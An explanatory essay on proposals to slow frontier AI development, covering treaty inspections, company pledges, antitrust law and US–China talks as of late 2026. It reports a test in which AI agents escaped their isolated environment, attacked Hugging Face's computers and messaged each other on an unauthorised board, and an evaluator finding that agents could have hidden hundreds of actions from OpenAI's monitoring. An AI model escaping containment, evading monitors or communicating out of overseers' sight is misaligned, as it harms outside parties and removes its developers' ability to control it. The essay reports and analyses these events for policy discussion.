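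Better algorithms also make secret projects harder to find. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years, 1,000 in just over four and 100 in just over six. By then, inspectors would be looking for something the size of a shipping container instead of a facility the size of a power station's largest customers.

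The damage a successful cheat could do depends on what everyone else has been allowed to build. Under MIRI's treaty, a secret project that made progress could overtake the rest of the world, because everyone else would have stopped advancing their AI. Under Plan A, it would have to compete with official systems that had improved for years with far more chips. But one participant in the discussion of Plan A argues that a world full of data centres and robots would also give a secret AI much more to take over.

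The same participant would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips and the machines those factories depend on. He estimates that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to return to the frontier if the agreement failed. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives much less warning, because the chips would still exist. But Kokotajlo points out that 100,000 hidden chips would be worth much more in a world that had stopped making them, so dismantling the factories would protect well against a country that openly left the agreement but less well against one that had cheated from the start.

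### Who would control the agreement?

An organisation that can find every large group of chips, read developers' code and question researchers could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first aligned superintelligence. They propose limiting the inspectors' authority to a narrow purpose and having several countries share that authority.

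This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. If it is decades away, the treaty would create the powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. Sharing control between the United States and China would stop either from using the treaty against the other, but it would protect everyone else less. Either government could veto changes to the rules, while other countries would need their approval to own large numbers of chips. A Chinese dissident or an American critic of the government might find it hard to prove that an investigation into forbidden research was politically motivated.

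Inspectors' powers would probably have to grow if algorithms kept improving. Inspectors who begin with data centres would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their proposal would restrict research to avoid this, while Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two. Plan A ends by giving AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other powers that could destroy the agreement. If people were wrong to trust those systems, they might have no way to take the powers back.

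Even with better inspections, the United States and China would also have to agree on how to share the benefits. Friedman argues that Plan A makes an agreement attractive to China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is unlikely to accept. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to keep China weak. Each government might prefer some agreement to an unrestricted race but still reject the one offered. They could prepare the inspections before settling this, and the Institute for Progress recommends using the existing US–China talks on AI to do so.

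## Do the conditions for cooperation hold today?

According to the game models, rivals are more likely to hold back if they fear the same catastrophe, doubt that the winner will take everything, can see what the others are doing, and can commit themselves to restraint. A strong condition can partly make up for a weak one. For example, a state that fears catastrophe enough will hold back without trusting anybody. By early December 2026, the leading American companies came closer to meeting these conditions than the American and Chinese governments did, but neither group had announced an agreement to slow down.

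### What the companies are afraid of

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the open letter of March 2023. According to Inc. Russia, he complained that it missed most of the technical nuance and didn't explain where a pause was needed. His position had changed considerably by June 2026, when he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post proposing an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) reports. But the post also listed "Build an automated AI researcher" among OpenAI's three main goals.

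In July 2026, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the letter, and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 2023 open letter had called for an immediate pause, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence. The employees weren't asking anyone to stop yet, so their letter was much easier for companies to support.

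The Hugging Face incident of the same month made the danger more concrete. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Roughly 95% ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the agents escaped from their isolated environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face's computers. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other development. The attack did little damage, but a leading developer had lost control of its own systems during a test. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them, since Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents.

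Altman now says that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. On 30 November he went further and asked for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures grew.

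Other companies' intentions are less clear. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't support any specific policy. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article critical of Amodei. These releases alone reveal little about Google's intentions, since Anthropic also released two frontier models in November.

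According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about failures that customers notice, since a company whose agent deletes its customers' databases will lose customers. But companies use their best models for their own research before anybody can buy them, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe aren't customers. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, seems more worried than Zuckerberg. VOA quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

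### What a company could win

The race between companies doesn't look winner-takes-all so far. Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and customers can switch between them. Altman has written that no single laboratory should accumulate outsized power. But he and Amodei expect AI to do more and more AI research, and a company that expected this to make a lead of a few months permanent would find it much harder to wait.

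Investors may also make waiting harder. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI has filed confidentially to do the same. According to Clubic, their valuations reached $1 trillion or more. Companies worth this much have to earn very large profits to satisfy their shareholders, so their managers have a reason to protect even a temporary lead. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that before the sale, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

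So far, Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. However, the AI Futures Project estimates that such a postponement delays the full automation of AI research by only two or three days. The delay could therefore affect Anthropic's sales a lot while barely changing when AI becomes dangerous. Its benefit depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Amodei says the company will use them to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

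Even a company that wants everyone to slow down has to be fairly sure that all its main rivals will join. In the first trust dilemma above, pausing was better if the other side was more than 50% likely to pause too. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the pause, each must be at least 84% likely to join. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might adjust its pace together with other laboratories, but that some of them might not agree, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). If the others have the same doubts, each may wait for someone else to go first.

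### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September, Amodei set out three steps: giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

Anthropic has largely done what it promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees. According to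 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, no other evaluator has this much freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI allowed much less in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and they worked on its devices, which had to stay in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards,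 but neither METR nor Redwood has checked. The pilot ended before Altman made his promise, so it doesn't show that he broke it, but finding the flaw does show that a visit can be useful even under restrictive terms.

Mowshowitz thinks that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully met in practice, because companies have trade secrets to protect even when they have nothing else to hide. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's estimate of the company's research speed.

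For pacing, though, rivals need to know only roughly how capable a company's unreleased models are and whether the company is keeping its promises, not how the models work. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting researchers use any new frontier model to improve future models, except for safety work. Competitors can't see whether Anthropic follows this rule, but someone with access to its internal records could probably check and publish a yes or no. Evaluators in only one or two companies can't do this for the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have signed a White House accord that supports independent evaluation, but the accord is voluntary, and evaluation can mean anything from a short test to METR's desk at Anthropic.

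### Promises a company can take back

A company that slows down alone can speed up again whenever it likes. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its main safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change was reasonable for a company that thinks a careless rival in the lead would be worse, but it showed that Anthropic may drop its pledges when competition gets tougher. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a pledge of the same kind, and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describes it as experimental.

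Amodei thinks good practices can spread without an agreement, because companies compete for staff as well as customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. This rewards restraint, though Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get the job. It also works best for practices that would set a company back less than losing good researchers, which probably includes using evaluators but probably not going six months without a new model.

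Companies could bind themselves more firmly through an agreement, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and Holland & Knight warn that a promise to improve AI more slowly can look like such an agreement. Safety research is easier to share. In 2014 the antitrust authorities said that exchanging technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

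Lawyers disagree about what would happen if companies made such an agreement anyway. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and are therefore lawful. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have harmed their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures that delayed releases only as a side effect. Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and chief executives' praise for each other's essays doesn't necessarily amount to one.

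One European case shows why the authorities are wary. Several carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies could similarly agree to do no more than a common safety standard requires. Before approving an agreement that no company trains a stronger model until it passes a test, a regulator would have to make sure the agreement didn't also stop companies from doing more than the test requires.

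The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what they want to do. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and the department can review a proposed collaboration before it begins. But in mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included a question for experts about whether an agreement to slow down would need special protection.

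A law would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't have to agree on anything with one another. In November Amodei proposed five principles for one:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models, including models they use only internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
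3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A new frontier model waits 60 to 90 days before it can help to build stronger ones.
5. Authorities can stop the training or use of highly capable models that don't meet safety standards.

He compares AI to aviation and medicines, where one careless company can endanger the public even if the others behave well. The fifth principle is the most important for pacing because an authority with the power to stop training could slow the whole industry, while a waiting period slows only one source of progress. This principle is also the hardest to write into law, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough.

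A law became more likely when the Democrats won control of the next Congress, which takes over in January 2027. Some Democrats want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But President Trump can veto any such bill, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) points out, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

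Commitment is therefore the weakest condition for the companies. Several of them say they are afraid, the market still has room for more than one winner, and outsiders have begun to look inside the companies. But only the companies' own policies stop them from speeding up again. The clearest sign of change would be a law requiring a waiting period, or a Justice Department decision to let companies agree on one. It would also be good evidence if a company kept waiting after evaluators reported that a rival had overtaken it, because that is when a company is most likely to break its promise.

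### Do the leaders gain from slowing down?

Critics think the leading companies want to slow down to stay ahead. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, doesn't want a few companies with similar commercial interests to write the rules. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, calls the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel.

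Slowing down could benefit the largest developers in two ways. Tests, audits and reports cost a company with billions in revenue very little, but they could keep a small competitor out of the market. And if the leaders all agreed to train fewer models, each could spend less without losing customers to the others. Altman himself says it is hard to slow down without letting the largest developers close the market. He also thinks some people may have used real dangers, consciously or not, as an argument for keeping AI in a few hands.

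Some of Amodei's proposals fit this charge better than others. A waiting period for frontier models slows the leaders while everyone behind them keeps going, so it should help followers catch up. If a leader is six months ahead and a 90-day wait delays it by one month, it loses a sixth of its lead. Mandatory audits are more likely to protect incumbents, but lawmakers could exempt companies that don't train frontier models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they comply with the new law, and wants states to be free to pass stricter rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either.

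A company can profit from a policy that is also good for everyone else. The profit motive is a reason to have someone other than the companies write the rules, but it isn't enough reason to reject the policy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, asks who would watch the officials with the power to shut a model down. Amodei's answer to misbehaviour by companies relies heavily on a competent regulator, and an official could favour a company, give in to political pressure or make a bad judgement. Courts and published reasons for each decision would help, but they would also slow the regulator down.

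### What Washington and Beijing are afraid of

President Trump has called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. But in November he said that AI, though "almost completely good", had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

On paper, the Chinese government is closer to Amodei. In a safety framework published in September, an official standards body warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and might develop beyond human anticipation and control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia in Beijing, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, Enikos' *Κίνα* reports. Even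 Gao Wen, who said that "development is paramount", accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chaired the same discussion, added that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. Though he didn't say so, that is a strong reason to slow down before anyone sees a model cross them.

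China's leaders haven't drawn it either. The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that in October the Communist Party and the cabinet asked for breakthroughs in AI, more computing power and faster adoption. They also asked for systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Beijing plans to develop AI quickly and control it well, which Amodei thinks companies can't do at the present speed.

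The two governments do share a fear of accidents and misuse. War on the Rocks (2026) mentions a false intelligence report, generated by AI, that nearly led to a war between them in the spring of 2026. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This rule reduces the danger that a machine starts a war. But a government can follow it and still build superintelligence as fast as it can, so it doesn't reduce the danger that developers lose control of a machine much cleverer than they are.

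### Winning, or freezing the other side's lead

Trump's view is that whoever wins AI wins, which puts an extremely high value on coming first. China's current five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Neither phrase suggests that second place is good enough, even if they don't necessarily mean that one side will dominate the other forever.

Katzke and Futerman argued that states should be more cautious if they believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage, because a system that could defeat any army would also be very dangerous to its owner. Trump seems to believe in the advantage but not the danger. This combination is the worst for cooperation, because in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that expects a large advantage from winning and little harm from a catastrophe races whatever its rival does.

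Trump also thinks the United States is far ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after meeting Xi in September, Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six or seven months, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A longer lead should make a careful leader more willing to slow down, since it can do so and still stay ahead. Trump draws the opposite conclusion, that a country with a lead has no reason to open itself up to the one behind.

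China sees proposals to slow AI down as a way to keep it behind. The state newspaper China Daily called the American executives' position a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance after chip restrictions failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, says that Beijing considers AI essential to its sovereignty and won't slow down on terms set by American companies.

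China Daily has a point, because Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He says openly that democracies should keep as much of their lead as possible. China would have to slow down while it is behind, and then stay behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that is behind has less reason to hold back, but a credible promise to leave the loser a fair share can change its mind. Amodei's three steps contain no such promise. But his plan isn't simply containment, since he wants to slow American companies first, which a country that only wanted to keep its rival down would be unlikely to do.

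China also mixes safety with competition. It has proposed restricting the export of 23 AI technologies, including the trained weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of some of its largest and best models. The Commerce Ministry says the restrictions are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). They could keep dangerous models from criminals and valuable ones from competitors. They would exempt technology that is already public, so they would do little about models that Chinese companies have published for anyone to download.

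### A channel without inspectors

In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Bessent wanted relations between the world's two leading AI powers to go "from opaque to more transparent." But War on the Rocks points out that the agreement includes no way to verify or enforce anything. It also doesn't restrict what either side may build.

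Direct communication between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a war. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick call with evidence could persuade it otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. Such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing military information that it had promised to provide under a European agreement. Even then, the other side can treat the silence as a warning, which it would not have had without the arrangement.

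For a slowdown, each government would need to know how capable the other's unreleased models were and how many chips it was using to train the next one. The incident channel would tell each government about some of the other's accidents, but wouldn't provide this information. The governments haven't yet agreed on which incidents to report. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, says they first have to agree on what an AI accident is.

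It isn't clear that the channel works. Trump and Xi were supposed to settle the details in Shenzhen, but in early December The Free Press Journal described the status of both the talks and the channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit. Trade moved faster than AI. The Board of Trade that the two countries set up this year first met on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture plans to hold its first meeting soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A consultant in that article suggested that easy subjects like farm exports could build trust for harder ones like AI.

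The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is weaker than the September agreement because neither government put it in writing. The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether both sides think they agreed to the same thing. There is also no international organisation that could turn such statements into rules. Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025, but the United States has rejected regulation by international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

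None of the four conditions holds firmly between the American and Chinese governments, but the weakest is a shared fear of catastrophe. Inspectors and treaties can help governments that want to slow down together, but they are of little use while the American president calls the main reason for slowing down a hoax. Chinese officials acknowledge some of the danger but don't want to accept second place, so a change of mind in Washington would not be enough without a better offer to China.

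A joint written statement naming loss of control or recursive self-improvement as a danger to both countries would suggest that this was changing. An incident report sent through the new channel would be stronger evidence than another announcement about the channel, since a country would be admitting something embarrassing to its rival. The strongest evidence would be a restriction that either government placed on its own developers and let the other side check. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
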